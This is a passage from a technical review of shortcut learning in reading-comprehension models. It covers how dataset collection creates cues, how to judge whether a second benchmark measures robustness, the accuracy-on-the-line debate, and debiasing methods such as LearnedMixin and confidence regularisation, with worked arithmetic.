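Some cues would probably appear however people collected the data. In English, "who" questions call for a person and "when" questions call for a time, so the question word narrows down the answer in any dataset. Sentences about a topic also tend to use the topic's vocabulary. Competent readers use both cues, and a model goes wrong only when it relies on them without checking what the sentence means.

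Liu and colleagues provide indirect evidence that matching words is broadly useful. They generated artificial benchmarks and checked whether these ranked 20 question-answering methods in the same order as human-written benchmarks did. The rankings agreed closely only when the artificial questions rewarded abilities that also help with human-written ones, such as recognising repeated words and paraphrases. But the study did not measure how much the resulting models relied on word matching.

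Natural Questions takes its questions from real searches, so it can help identify cues that come from ordinary language. But Google's search also selected its pages, so the words that a question and its page share may come from the users, the search engine or both.

A question can also share many words with a passage without those words showing where the answer is. *Decoding Open-Ended Information Seeking Goals from Eye Movements in Reading* (2025), a study of human readers, measured this overlap in OneStopQA, a reading test in which the relevant stretch of the passage is marked for each question. About 46% of a question's words occurred in the passage, compared with 53% in SQuAD. 33% occurred in the relevant stretch and 28% in the rest of the passage, so single words hardly distinguished the two. Pairs of adjacent words distinguished them better, with 10% occurring in the relevant stretch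 and 3% in the rest.

QuALITY reports a similar result for multiple-choice answers. Picking the option with the largest share of its words in the article was right only 26.6% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Some shared words may be unavoidable in ordinary language, but these datasets suggest that how people collect questions affects how well those words predict the answer.

### Rules that are easy to learn

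Several rules can work on the same dataset, and training favours some of them. In *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?*, Lai, Zhang and colleagues (2021) tested whether models learn shortcuts before harder skills. For each of several thousand SQuAD questions, they made one version with a shortcut and one without.

In their first dataset, the shortcut was to find the only name, place or time that fitted the question word:

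1. Take a "who", "when" or "where" question and paraphrase it by translating it into German, then Chinese, then back into English.
2. Keep it only if no more than a quarter of its main words still occur in the answer sentence.
3. For the hard version, pair it with the full passage.
4. For the shortcut version, delete the other sentences that contain a possible answer of the right type.

For the bridge question, step 4 would delete the sentence about Edwin Pike, leaving Clara Voss as the only person mentioned. A second dataset used word matching as the shortcut. Its shortcut version included both the original answer sentence and a paraphrase of it, while its hard version included only the paraphrase.

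The construction mostly worked. Of 80 sampled questions, 76 were answerable. The shortcut worked on 36 of the 40 shortcut versions, and 30 of the 36 answerable hard versions required recognising a paraphrase.

Lai and colleagues varied the share of shortcut versions in the training data. On the first dataset, BiDAF scored 69 F1 on hard questions after training only on hard versions, but 55 when 90% of its training questions were shortcut versions. Its score on shortcut questions changed much less. BERT scored higher overall but also got worse at hard questions as the share of shortcut versions rose. Both models showed the same trend on the second dataset.

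The researchers conclude that a high share of shortcut questions makes it harder for models to learn to recognise paraphrases. But they kept the total number of training questions fixed, so when 90% were shortcut questions, only about 630 of the first dataset's 6,306 were hard. The drop may come partly from having fewer hard examples. Training a model on those 630 questions alone would show how much the shortcut questions contributed.

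The team also measured how easy each version was to learn. BERT took 250 training steps to reach 90% F1 on its training questions with the shortcut versions and 350 with the hard ones. The team then blocked part of BERT's last layer to limit the information available for choosing an answer. BERT reached 91% with 96 of the layer's units on the shortcut versions but needed 384 on the hard ones.

When Lai and colleagues mixed shortcut and hard versions of questions in the training data, models learned the shortcut first. With 90% shortcut questions, BiDAF's score on those questions rose quickly during the first 300 steps, and its score on hard questions hardly changed over the next 800. With 10%, the gap between the two scores peaked at 27 points, then narrowed to 24 as the model improved on hard questions. Lai and colleagues suggest that once a shortcut answers most of the training questions,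 the few remaining errors do little to change the model. All their data came from SQuAD, so the experiments don't show whether this happens with other datasets.

Shinoda and colleagues compared shortcuts on two datasets. In the experiment described earlier, models trained only on questions where the position, word-matching and type-matching rules all worked came to prefer the position rule on both datasets. No training question favoured one rule over another, so that preference must have come from the model or from how easy each rule was to learn. The models' scores on questions where only the position rule worked rose sharply in the first several hundred training steps.

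To measure ease of learning, they used minimum description length, the number of bits needed to send someone the answers when they already have the questions and passages. If a model gives the right answer a probability of p, sending that answer costs −log₂ p bits. A probability of 1/2 costs 1 bit and a probability of 1/1,024 costs 10. The procedure goes as follows:

1. Send the first 0.1% of the answers, treating every possible answer as equally likely.
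2. Train a new model on all the questions whose answers the receiver now has.
3. Use its probabilities to send the next portion of answers, and add up the cost.
4. Repeat with larger and larger portions until all the answers are sent.

The total is

L = Σ −log₂ p(yₙ | xₙ)

where xₙ is a question with its passage, yₙ is its answer, and p comes from the model trained on the earlier portions. A model that learns quickly soon gives right answers high probabilities, so an easy rule produces a short description.

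The researchers applied this to sets of questions on which only one of the three rules worked. The table gives the average over five runs, in thousands of bits.

| Only rule that works | SQuAD, BERT | SQuAD, RoBERTa | Natural Questions, BERT | Natural Questions, RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 4.65 | 4.22 | 6.28 | 5.37 |
| Word matching | 4.94 | 3.73 | 12.24 | 9.08 |
| Type matching | 5.75 | 4.52 | 11.76 | 8.83 |

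Each SQuAD set had 1,400 questions, so BERT's 4,650 bits for position comes to about 3.3 bits per answer. Choosing at random among 9,000 possible spans would take about 13 bits. The SQuAD and Natural Questions totals aren't comparable, because each Natural Questions set had 4,000 questions.

On Natural Questions, position was clearly the easiest rule for both models to learn. On SQuAD, position was easier than word matching for BERT by only 0.29, not much more than the variation between runs. For RoBERTa on SQuAD, word matching was easier than position, at 3.73 against 4.22 (lower is easier). Shinoda and colleagues suggest that RoBERTa is better than BERT at learning to match words. The two models have the same architecture, so their pre-training probably affects which shortcuts are easy for them to learn.

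The sets also contain different questions, and some may be easier for reasons unrelated to the rule. For instance, the type-matching set, unlike the others, includes only questions whose answers are named entities. The experiment in which all three rules worked doesn't have this problem in training, because every rule applied to the same questions.

The order was different in multiple-choice tests, where Shinoda and colleagues' models initially favoured options that shared words with the passage and question, but ended up relying more on individual words that often appear in correct options. The team suggest that a pre-trained model may already be able to spot repeated words, but needs hundreds of training steps to learn which words are common in a particular dataset's correct options. If so, a model can use word matching from the start on any dataset. The preference isn't fixed, though.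 *Lexical Generalization Improves with Larger Models and Longer Training* found that models cope better with changes in word overlap when they are larger or train for longer.

### How data collection and learning combine

Ease of learning alone doesn't explain which rules models use when trained on ordinary SQuAD. Position was usually the easiest of the three rules to learn, but Mikula and colleagues found no measurable reliance on it in any of their models, while all the SQuAD-trained ones relied on question-word distance. This is probably because the position rule fails on about two-thirds of SQuAD's training questions. Matching words finds the right sentence for about four-fifths of the validation questions, so training penalises it much less often.

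How often a cue works doesn't fully explain how much models rely on it either. Word matching finds the right sentence far less often in NewsQA than in SQuAD, yet models trained on the two datasets relied on the measured shortcuts about equally. Data collection may determine which rules work well enough to be worth learning, and a model may then learn whichever of those rules are easiest for it to pick up. Models trained on two datasets could therefore learn the same shortcut even if it works more often in one of them.

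The evidence for this account is uneven. Parmar and colleagues found that changing the instructions changed the questions, but only in how they began, and the test involved only ten students. The evidence for the effect of seeing the passage comes from comparing datasets that also differ in other ways, and the effect of Wikipedia's style is an inference. In studies of how models learn shortcuts, Lai and colleagues varied the share of shortcut questions directly, and Shinoda and colleagues found the same preference on two datasets, but both teams used specially selected or altered questions.

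None of these studies traced a shortcut from a collection method to a trained model's reliance on it. To do that, researchers could collect questions about the same passages by two methods, train several different pre-trained models on each set, and measure how much each model relies on each shortcut. If reliance changed with the collection method, it would come from the data. If it changed mainly with the choice of pre-trained model, much of the shared shortcut would have come from pre-training, and building the datasets differently would do less to remove it.

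## What a good score on a second benchmark shows

Suppose model A answers 90% of questions correctly where a shortcut works and 55% elsewhere, while model B gets 84% and 74%. Model A relies on the shortcut much more, with a gap of 35 points against B's 10. If the shortcut works on a share s of a dataset's questions, the two scores in per cent are

A = 90s + 55(1 − s)

B = 84s + 74(1 − s)

| Share of questions where the shortcut works | Model A | Model B |
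|---|---|---|
| 85% (the training dataset) | 84.75 | 82.5 |
| 80% | 83 | 82 |
| 76% | 81.6 | 81.6 |
| 40% | 69 | 78 |

With both models trained on the 85% dataset, A scores higher than B on that dataset and on the 80% one, but B leads by 9 points on the 40% one. A researcher who tested only on the first two might call A the more robust model. B scores 19 points higher than A on questions where the shortcut fails and 6 points lower where it works, so A leads only when the shortcut works on more than 76% of questions (19 / (19 + 6) = 0.76).

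A second dataset with a share of 40% is realistic. Using word matching, Trischler and colleagues found the right sentence less than half as often in NewsQA as in SQuAD, though that rate is only a rough guide to how often a shortcut would work.

Comparing the models' drops between datasets instead of their scores helps a little. From the 85% dataset to the 80% one, A loses 1.75 points and B loses 0.5, which correctly identifies A as the model that relies more on the shortcut. These drops are small because each equals the model's gap multiplied by the change in the share, which is only 5 points here. Real drops between datasets are often 30 points or more, mostly for reasons that may be unrelated to this shortcut, so a difference of 1.25 points would not be noticeable. If the shortcut worked equally often on both datasets, it would add nothing to either model's drop.

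A score and a share together do guarantee something. A model can't get more than 100% of the shortcut questions right, so if its overall score is y, its score on the anti-shortcut examples is at least

(y − 100s) / (1 − s)

Model A's 83% on the 80% dataset means it answered at least 15% of the anti-shortcut examples correctly, while Model B's 78% on the 40% dataset means it answered at least about 63% of them correctly. Model B's lower overall score is therefore much better evidence of robustness, but readers can only tell this if they know what share of each dataset the shortcut solves.

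### Ten models ranked by score and by reliance

The arithmetic shows that a score on a second dataset can mislead, but not how often this happens with real datasets. Štefánik and colleagues tested this with the ten SQuAD-trained models whose reliance they had measured. They ranked the models by exact match on each of five other datasets and on SQuAD's own validation questions, then compared each ranking with the ranking by reliance. If a high score on a second dataset were a good sign of low reliance, the two rankings would mostly agree.

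They measured agreement with Kendall's τ, which considers every pair of models. A pair agrees if the model with the higher score is also the one that relies less on shortcuts. With C agreeing pairs, D disagreeing pairs and n models,

τ = (C − D) / (n(n − 1)/2)

The ten models form 45 pairs. A pair agrees if the model with the higher score on Natural Questions also has the smaller average drop on questions where shortcuts are unavailable. T5-large and BERT-base agree, because T5-large scored higher (67.8% against 45.9%) and had the smaller drop (4.65% against 7.15%). T5-large and ELECTRA-large disagree, because ELECTRA-large scored lower (62.2%) but had a smaller drop (3.61%). In total, 25 pairs agree and 20 disagree, so τ is (25 − 20)/45, or about 0.11.

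The table gives the same count for each test set, using the scores and drops that the paper reports. The last column repeats the count but leaves answer length out of the average drop, because people also find long answers harder to match.

| Test set | Pairs that agree | Pairs that disagree | τ from these pairs | τ in the paper's figure | τ without answer length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 40 | 5 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0.64 |
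| SQuAD (in-distribution) | 39 | 5 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| AdversarialQA | 39 | 6 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.60 |
| NewsQA | 37 | 7 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| SearchQA | 26 | 18 | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| Natural Questions | 25 | 20 | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.24 |

Where a row has only 44 pairs, two models had the same score. The paper's values differ slightly from the counts because Štefánik and colleagues ranked the models on each feature separately and averaged the ranks.

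Two unrelated rankings of ten models would still agree or disagree somewhat by chance. The standard deviation of τ in that case is

√(2(2n + 5) / (9n(n − 1)))

which is about 0.25 for ten models. The values for Natural Questions and SearchQA are therefore compatible with no relation at all, and also with a modest one. The other four are about three standard deviations above zero, so they are very unlikely to be luck. But the differences among those four are small enough to be chance, and four of the ten models are versions of RoBERTa, so the sample is less varied than it looks.

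The evidence is weak for the paper's further conclusion that some second datasets reveal reliance on shortcuts much better than in-distribution testing does. TriviaQA beats SQuAD's own questions by 0.81 to 0.70 when the ranks are averaged, but by only one agreeing pair when the drops are averaged. If answer length is excluded, SQuAD's own questions do best. They also do about as well as any other test set on question-word distance, the clearest shortcut in these models. By the paper's figures, τ for that feature is 0.81 on SQuAD, 0.82 on AdversarialQA and 0.78 on TriviaQA.

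The comparison unfairly favors SQuAD. Štefánik and colleagues measured reliance on shortcuts using the same validation questions that the SQuAD scores come from, and they divided each gap by the model's accuracy on those questions. A model that happened to do well on them would therefore tend to look less reliant on shortcuts. A fairer comparison would use half of the questions for the SQuAD scores and the other half to measure reliance.

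### What separates Natural Questions from TriviaQA

Much of the agreement on TriviaQA comes from comparing large models with smaller ones. Five of the ten models are large, and the five smaller ones are four base-size models and a distilled RoBERTa, meaning one trained to imitate another model. The 45 pairs of models divide up as follows.

| Pairs of models | Agree on TriviaQA | Agree on Natural Questions |
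|---|---|---|
| Both large (10 pairs) | 7 | 7 |
| Neither large (10 pairs) | 9 | 8 |
| One large, one not (25 pairs) | 24 | 10 |

The two datasets do almost equally well within each size group. Nearly all the difference between them comes from the 25 pairs of one large and one smaller model. On TriviaQA, every large model beat every smaller one, and the large model also relied less on shortcuts in 24 of those pairs. On Natural Questions, four of the five large models scored below both base-size RoBERTa models.

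This makes the high τ for TriviaQA less impressive. Larger models tend to be better at many things, including reading longer and messier passages, so a dataset could rank them first without containing any anti-shortcut examples. TriviaQA's ranking may reflect general ability, which is associated with low reliance on shortcuts in this sample.

The low τ for Natural Questions is also harder to attribute to shortcuts. A large DeBERTa, another successor of BERT, scored 89.3% on SQuAD but only 54.2% on Natural Questions, nearly 9 points less than the base-size RoBERTas. Štefánik and colleagues suspect that the format is responsible. SearchQA's passages contain markers between snippets, and those in Natural Questions contain references within the text. A model trained only on SQuAD has had no training on either, so the scores may partly measure how well it handles unfamiliar markup. Removing the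 markup and retesting the same ten models would settle this without any new training.

The top of the ranking matters most for choosing the best model, and it is where the datasets' rankings differ most. ELECTRA-large relied least on shortcuts, but it came first only on SearchQA, where the overall ranking is barely related to shortcut reliance. DeBERTa came first on AdversarialQA and on TriviaQA, where it beat ELECTRA-large by 0.08 points. T5-large came first on NewsQA and Natural Questions.

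Some figures in the paper need correcting before anyone reuses them:

- TriviaQA's τ is 0.81 in a figure and 0.87 in a table. The paper's own scores reproduce 0.81.
- AdversarialQA's τ is likewise 0.76 in one place and 0.78 in the other.
- The "average OOD" score includes the SQuAD score, which is in-distribution. Leaving it out lowers the averages by 7 or 8 points but keeps the models in the same order.
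- The text puts the cost of choosing a model by NewsQA or Natural Questions at 23% more reliance. By the detailed results it is 29%, since T5-large's average drop is 4.65% and ELECTRA-large's is 3.61%.

Even the corrected figure makes T5-large look worse than it is. Most of the extra reliance comes from answer length, and the difference falls to about 17% without that feature. T5-large had the smallest drop of all ten models on question-word distance.

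### Why benchmarks can agree about methods

Liu and colleagues provide the best evidence that results carry over from one question-answering benchmark to another. They took 20 modelling approaches published between 2016 and 2020, each consisting of a design and a training procedure. The approaches ranged from early networks such as BiDAF to large versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA. The team trained and tested each approach separately on each of 32 benchmarks, with six settings of the training options for every combination, for a total of 3,840 experiments. They then checked whether different benchmarks ranked the approaches in the same order.

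The comparison covered six benchmarks with questions written by people: SQuAD, NewsQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, DROP and QAMR, which has short Wikipedia passages. τ ranged from 0.69, between DROP and Natural Questions, to 0.94, between SQuAD and QAMR. It was 0.92 between SQuAD and HotpotQA, even though HotpotQA was designed to have questions that require two paragraphs. An approach that improved results on SQuAD usually improved them on the other benchmarks too.

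When Liu and colleagues compared SQuAD with Natural Questions, they tested each model on the benchmark it was trained on. Each model could learn whatever cues its benchmark offered and still use them during testing. A high τ therefore means that improvements in method carry over to other benchmarks, provided that someone trains a new model on each. It doesn't mean that a model trained on SQuAD is robust enough to do well on other benchmarks, and Liu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that such models are not.

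For the 20 approaches that Liu and colleagues retrained on each benchmark, τ between SQuAD and Natural Questions is 0.84. The scores of Štefánik and colleagues' ten models, which trained only on SQuAD, give a τ of about 0.13. The comparison is loose because the 20 approaches ranged from 65% to 89% on SQuAD and the ten models only from 81% to 89%, and models with similar scores are harder to rank consistently. But Liu and colleagues also found close agreement among the pre-trained approaches alone.

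Agreement between benchmarks is also compatible with shared shortcuts. Liu and colleagues built a benchmark, FuzzySyntheticQA, that contains almost nothing except word matching:

1. Draw 150 words at random from a vocabulary of 68,429 to make a "passage".
2. Pick one of the words as the answer.
3. Take the words around it, up to ten, and replace the answer with a blank to make a "question".
4. Disguise the question by swapping some words for related ones, moving words up to three places and deleting about a fifth of them.

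The passages in FuzzySyntheticQA are meaningless, so a model only has to find the place where the surrounding words resemble the question. Yet approaches without pre-training ranked in nearly the same order on FuzzySyntheticQA as on SQuAD. For those approaches, much of the apparent progress on SQuAD could have been better word matching.

Pre-trained approaches did not fit this pattern, because pre-training gave no advantage on FuzzySyntheticQA. The lack of real sentences was not the only cause, since τ with SQuAD for pre-trained approaches was −0.19 even on the same type of question made from ordinary Wikipedia passages.

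The team then built a benchmark that required more than word matching, again without natural language. The passages in WikidataSyntheticQA are lists of 50 facts from Wikidata, a public database. One list covers the astronaut Mae Jemison and her shuttle mission. Each fact has a subject, a relation and an object, and each question is a fact with one part missing. Questions may also use another name for the subject, reverse the relation (from "employer" to "employee") or replace an organisation with its type (from "NASA" to "space agency"). This benchmark ranked both pre-trained and other approaches much as SQuAD did. When the team removed the alternative names, nearly every approach got almost everything right, so the benchmark could no longer separate them.

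So the agreement among benchmarks has at least two possible sources. Approaches without pre-training may have been getting better at word matching, while pre-training seems to have added knowledge of which words and relations mean the same thing. That knowledge is useful for the task itself, and a better model should have it. Ranking approaches by score can't show how much each source contributed on SQuAD.

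Liu and colleagues also found that benchmarks can agree even when one has a small training set or automatically made questions. Cutting SQuAD's training set from about 88,000 questions to 20,000 gave a τ of 0.94 with the full version, and cutting it to 1,000 still gave 0.77. Fill-in-the-blank questions made automatically from children's books reached 0.85 to 0.88. Some tests did not agree, however, such as the bAbI tasks, which use short computer-generated stories. Most approaches were either nearly perfect or close to guessing on these tasks, so there were few differences to rank.

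Results on ReCoRD, a fill-in-the-blank test about news, agreed with results on SQuAD only for the stronger approaches. ReCoRD excludes every question that one strong model without pre-training answered correctly, and approaches weaker than that model did poorly on the remaining questions. AdversarialQA was built with a similar filter. A ranking on such a dataset depends partly on the model used for filtering.

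These results are limited because all 20 approaches came from papers that had reported scores on SQuAD. Researchers probably would not have published an approach that did badly there, so the study was unlikely to include one that fails on SQuAD and succeeds elsewhere.

### Scores as forecasts

Other researchers kept the trained model fixed and changed only the test. In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) tested existing systems on newly built test sets, partly to find out whether years of testing on the same questions had inflated the scores. In *Exploring the Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) trained models on SQuAD and tested them on datasets including TriviaQA, NewsQA, SearchQA and Natural Questions.

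A score on a second benchmark helps predict how accurate a model will be on similar text. A SQuAD-trained model's NewsQA score is a better estimate of its accuracy on news articles than its SQuAD score. Whether the model relies on a shortcut matters less for this purpose, as long as the articles and questions it is used on resemble those in NewsQA. In the example at the start of the section, model A is the better choice for text where the shortcut works 80% of the time.

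A good score on a second benchmark doesn't reliably predict how a model will perform when the text changes. If a newspaper changed its house style so that names no longer appeared next to their verbs, readers couldn't tell from a good NewsQA score which of two models would lose more accuracy. Calling a model robust means claiming that it can handle such changes, so the claim needs tests where the shortcut fails.

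Adding more datasets may not solve the problem. If a shortcut works on 80% of the questions in each of five datasets, it also works on 80% of them on average. Štefánik and colleagues found that the average over their test sets had a τ of 0.76 with reliance on shortcuts, compared with 0.81 for TriviaQA alone. That difference is well within chance, but the result gives no reason to think that averaging makes the test more sensitive to shortcuts.

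### Accuracy on the line

Research on image recognition has found a pattern that seems to make robustness simple. When researchers plot many models' in-distribution accuracy against their out-of-distribution accuracy, the points often lie close to a rising line. *Accuracy on the Line* (2021), by Miller, Taori and colleagues, gave the pattern its name. The formal condition is that for every model,

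|Φ⁻¹(ID accuracy) − a · Φ⁻¹(OOD accuracy)| ≤ ε

where a is a constant and ε is a small allowance for scatter. Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution's cumulative curve. It stretches the scale near 0% and 100%, so that going from 98% to 99% counts for more than going from 50% to 51%. If a is positive, both accuracies rise together.

Many researchers have taken the pattern as a sign that spurious features do little harm, since models that fit their training data better also do better elsewhere. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that the tests are at fault, because most of the second datasets don't change the spurious features in a way that hurts models that rely on them. They call such a dataset misspecified as a test of robustness to those features.

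Adding a third model, M, to the two-model example shows how this can happen. M scores halfway between A and B in both groups, with 87% where the shortcut works and 64.5% elsewhere.

| Model | Training dataset (85%) | Second dataset (80%) | Second dataset (40%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, least reliant | 82.5 | 82 | 78 |
| M | 83.6 | 82.5 | 73.5 |
| A, most reliant | 84.75 | 83 | 69 |

Across the three models, accuracy on the 80% dataset rises linearly with accuracy on the training dataset, and every gain comes from relying more on the shortcut. On the 40% dataset, the same models' accuracy falls linearly as their training-dataset accuracy rises. A researcher who tested them only on the 80% dataset might conclude that shortcuts were no problem.

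*On Domain Generalization Datasets as Proxy Benchmarks for Causal Representation Learning*, an earlier workshop paper by three of the same researchers, describes one condition for a reliable test. Features that predict the answer without causing it must either have the opposite correlation with the answer in the second dataset or become sufficiently weak relative to noise. In the example, the shortcut is weak enough if it works on less than 76% of the questions. It can still work on most of them. At 60%, B leads A by 80 to 76.

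Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025) illustrates the argument with chest scans. A model was supposed to detect a collapsed lung, but many of the training images of collapsed lungs also showed a chest tube, which doctors insert after making the diagnosis. Testing the model on scans of untreated patients would reveal whether it relies on the tube, but testing it on scans from a second hospital would not if that hospital also scans patients after treating them.

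Salaudeen and colleagues examined widely used datasets and found that most still had accuracy on the line. According to Stanford HAI, the datasets were image collections and Civil Comments, a set of public comments from news sites that models classify as toxic or not. None of these involves question answering. For new tests, Salaudeen and colleagues recommend looking for events that naturally change the spurious features, such as a pandemic.

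### Applying the argument to question answering

The core of the argument applies to any task, whatever the models have learned. If accuracy on a second dataset exactly tracks accuracy on the first, both datasets rank the models in the same order, so the second doesn't help choose between them.

The practical advice carries over less well. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend that researchers favour benchmarks without accuracy on the line. Among Štefánik and colleagues' test sets, that would mean choosing Natural Questions and SearchQA, whose rankings correlate only weakly with the SQuAD ranking (τ of about 0.13 and 0.16), over TriviaQA (τ of 0.76). But the rankings on Natural Questions and SearchQA agree least with measured reliance, while TriviaQA's agrees well.

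The linear relationship between models' accuracy on two datasets can break down for reasons other than shortcuts. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can be enough to make in-distribution and out-of-distribution accuracy move in opposite directions, and that more data may not help. Its experiments used images, but unfamiliar markup in question-answering passages could similarly change how models rank. A missing relationship is therefore a reason to check what changed between the datasets before concluding that the test exposed a shortcut.

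Another reason is that these ten models show little of the conflict that the argument depends on. Salaudeen and colleagues are concerned with features that raise in-distribution accuracy and lower it elsewhere, as in models A and B. In most pairs of the ten models, the one with the higher SQuAD score relied less on the measured shortcuts, and only 5 of the 45 pairs went the other way. When general ability and low reliance go together, nearly any reasonable test will rank the models correctly, even if its scores rise with SQuAD scores.

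A second benchmark is most likely to mislead when the models being compared have similar ability but differ in their training data or method. Researchers who try to remove a shortcut from a model usually compare it with an otherwise identical model, so they can't rely on differences in ability to rank the two correctly. They need a second dataset where the shortcut often fails.

### Averages that hide a reversal

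A dataset can have accuracy on the line overall while a large part of it has the opposite. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, searched for such parts with a method they call OODSelect:

1. Train hundreds or thousands of varied models on the same data and record each one's in-distribution accuracy.
2. Record which models classify each out-of-distribution example correctly.
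3. Give every example a weight between 0 and 1, then adjust the weights step by step to make the correlation between the two accuracies as low as possible, while keeping the subset at a chosen size.
4. Recompute the correlation with models that played no part in the search.

Across models, the correlation between performance on their own data and performance on 71,433 chest X-rays from a new source was 0.86. In a subset of 55,000 of those X-rays, it was −0.60, so models that did better on their own data tended to do worse on most of the new images. The table gives the largest subset the team found with a correlation below −0.3.

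| Dataset | Task | Full test set | Largest subset | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays | Any medical finding or none | 71,433 | 55,000 | 77% |
| Civil Comments | Toxic or not | 52,823 | 25,000 | 47% |
| Camelyon, hospital 5 | Tumour or normal tissue | 146,722 | 60,000 | 41% |
| VLCS | Type of object | 2,656 | 800 | 30% |
| Terra Incognita | Species of animal | 6,122 | 1,500 | 25% |
| PACS | Type of object | 3,929 | 250 | 6% |

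A search for the lowest correlation will always find one that is below average, so the result has to be compared with controls. Randomly chosen subsets still had a strong positive correlation. Subsets of the examples that models most often got wrong had a correlation near zero, so choosing hard examples doesn't by itself explain the reversal. The reversal also held when the search and the check used models with different designs, though its strength changed.

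It's easy to read too much into these subsets, because a reversal doesn't need many anti-shortcut examples. For example, out of 1,000 questions from the dataset where the shortcut works 80% of the time, a subset could include all 200 where it fails and 600 of the 800 where it works. Model A gets 650 of these right and model B gets 652, so the order reverses even though the subset contains 80% of the questions and the shortcut still works on three-quarters of the subset. Similarly, the number of X-rays that mislead the models may be much smaller than 55,000.

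Wrong labels could also contribute. On a mislabelled X-ray, a model that reads the image correctly is marked wrong, while a worse model may match the wrong label by chance. Checking the most frequently misclassified examples does not fully rule this out, because models may also give different answers on mislabelled images. Experts could relabel a sample from inside and outside each subset to tell the explanations apart.

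Salaudeen and colleagues also tested models that classify images from a written description, without training on the dataset. Their accuracy on the selected subsets rose with their accuracy on the original data, with correlations from 0.62 to 1.00. The researchers do not count this as robustness. Either both sets of images were new to these models, as far as anyone knows, or the models had seen both during pre-training, so the usual distinction between in-distribution and out-of-distribution data doesn't apply.

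None of these datasets involves question answering, so it is unknown whether TriviaQA or NewsQA has a large subset of this type. Finding out with OODSelect would require hundreds of question-answering models. For known shortcuts, it is much less work to split the second dataset as Mikula and colleagues split SQuAD and score each part separately. Model A would then score 90 to model B's 84 on one part and 55 to B's 74 on the other, regardless of each part's share of the questions.

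### Checking a published robustness claim

Someone reading that a question-answering model is robust because it did well on a second dataset can ask:

1. **Which shortcut does the claim cover?** "Robust" alone is too vague to test.
2. **How often does the shortcut work on the second dataset?** If it works about as often as on the training dataset, a good score there is weak evidence. With the share and the score, the formula at the start of the section gives the lowest possible score on the anti-shortcut examples.
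3. **Do the researchers report the anti-shortcut examples separately?** A higher score on them is an improvement. A smaller gap alone is not enough.
4. **What are they comparing the model with?** A larger model may win on every dataset through general ability. A version of the same model with a similar in-distribution score is a better comparison.
5. **Does the claim concern a method or a trained model?** If the researchers retrained on every benchmark, their results support the method and do not show how any one model copes with a change of dataset.
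6. **Do they give each dataset's result?** An average can hide a dataset where the order reverses, and a researcher who tried several datasets may have reported only the favourable ones.
7. **Could the difference be chance?** On 1,000 questions, a lead of one point means little, and so does a lead from a single training run.
8. **How do people do on the same questions?** If their scores fall as much as the model's, the questions may be harder for reasons other than the shortcut.

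## Training models not to use a shortcut

Researchers usually judge a debiasing method by whether it raises scores on a second dataset. Those scores can rise while the model relies on the shortcut as much as before, so researchers have to measure reliance separately.

### Four methods and one question

In the original bridge passage, "Clara Voss" stands next to "designed", so a model can answer "Who designed the Harrow Bridge?" by picking the name nearest that word. Ordinary training rewards this as much as it rewards understanding the sentence. Debiasing methods reduce the influence of such examples.

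The simplest method is resampling. Mikula and colleagues split the training questions into two groups by a feature, such as question-word distance, and repeated questions from the smaller group until the groups were the same size. If SQuAD's training questions divide as its validation questions do, each question with a distant answer would appear about 5.4 times as often as the bridge question. But resampling would not repeat the altered passage about the cousin, because it belongs to the short-distance group even though the nearest-name rule fails on it.

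LearnedMixin uses a second model that can only follow the shortcut. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, trained this shortcut model first, then trained the main model in combination with it. If b is the shortcut model's probability for an answer and p is the main model's, the combined probability is

p̂ = softmax(log p + g · log b)

This amounts to multiplying p by b to the power g, then rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose that g is 1 and there are only three possible answers:

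| | Clara Voss | Edwin Pike | The ferry landing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcut model (b) | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Main model (p) | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Combined (p̂) | 0.89 | 0.07 | 0.04 |

Training pushes the main model towards the right answer in proportion to how far that answer's probability falls short of 1. The shortfall is 0.50 for the main model alone but only 0.11 for the combination, so the main model learns little from this example. On the passage about the cousin, the shortcut model would favour Edwin Pike. If it gave him a probability of 0.80 and Clara Voss 0.10, the combination would give her 0.16, and training would push the main model harder because the shortfall would be 0.84. After training, researchers use the main model without the shortcut model.

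The main model learns to set g for each example. Clark and colleagues showed why this helps by planting a cue in sentence pairs, along with a marker showing when the cue was random. With g fixed at 1, the model overcorrected on the random examples, assigning a probability of 22.5% instead of a third to the label the cue pointed to. With a learned g, it assigned 34.5%. But a model can also set g to zero and learn the shortcut itself, so the team added a penalty to discourage this.

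They reported gains of 9 points on Jia and Liang's passages with misleading sentences and 6 on a version of TriviaQA that kept certain kinds of question out of the training data. The misleading sentences target word matching directly, so the 9-point gain is better evidence than a gain on an ordinary second dataset. However, the team used the test sets to choose the strength of the penalty, which probably makes the version with the penalty look better than it is.

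Confidence regularisation changes the target instead. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Mind the Trade-off*, designed it because earlier methods lowered scores on the original dataset. It builds on distillation, in which a student model learns to reproduce a teacher model's probabilities instead of a single right answer. The teacher here is an ordinary model, and the method makes its probabilities less confident on examples that the shortcut solves. In the version that Wu and colleagues use, the target for answer j is

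tⱼ^(1−β) / Σₖ tₖ^(1−β)

where t is the teacher's probability. The weight β is the shortcut model's probability for the right answer, or zero if the shortcut model picks a wrong one. If the teacher gives the three answers 0.90, 0.06 and 0.04, and β is 0.8, the targets become 0.47, 0.27 and 0.25. The student still learns that Clara Voss is the best answer, but with less certainty. On the passage about the cousin, β is zero and the target stays at 0.90.

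Wu and colleagues' own method handles several shortcuts at once, using the four restricted models described earlier. It gives each shortcut a scaling factor,

F = 1 − (shortcut model's exact match / teacher's exact match)

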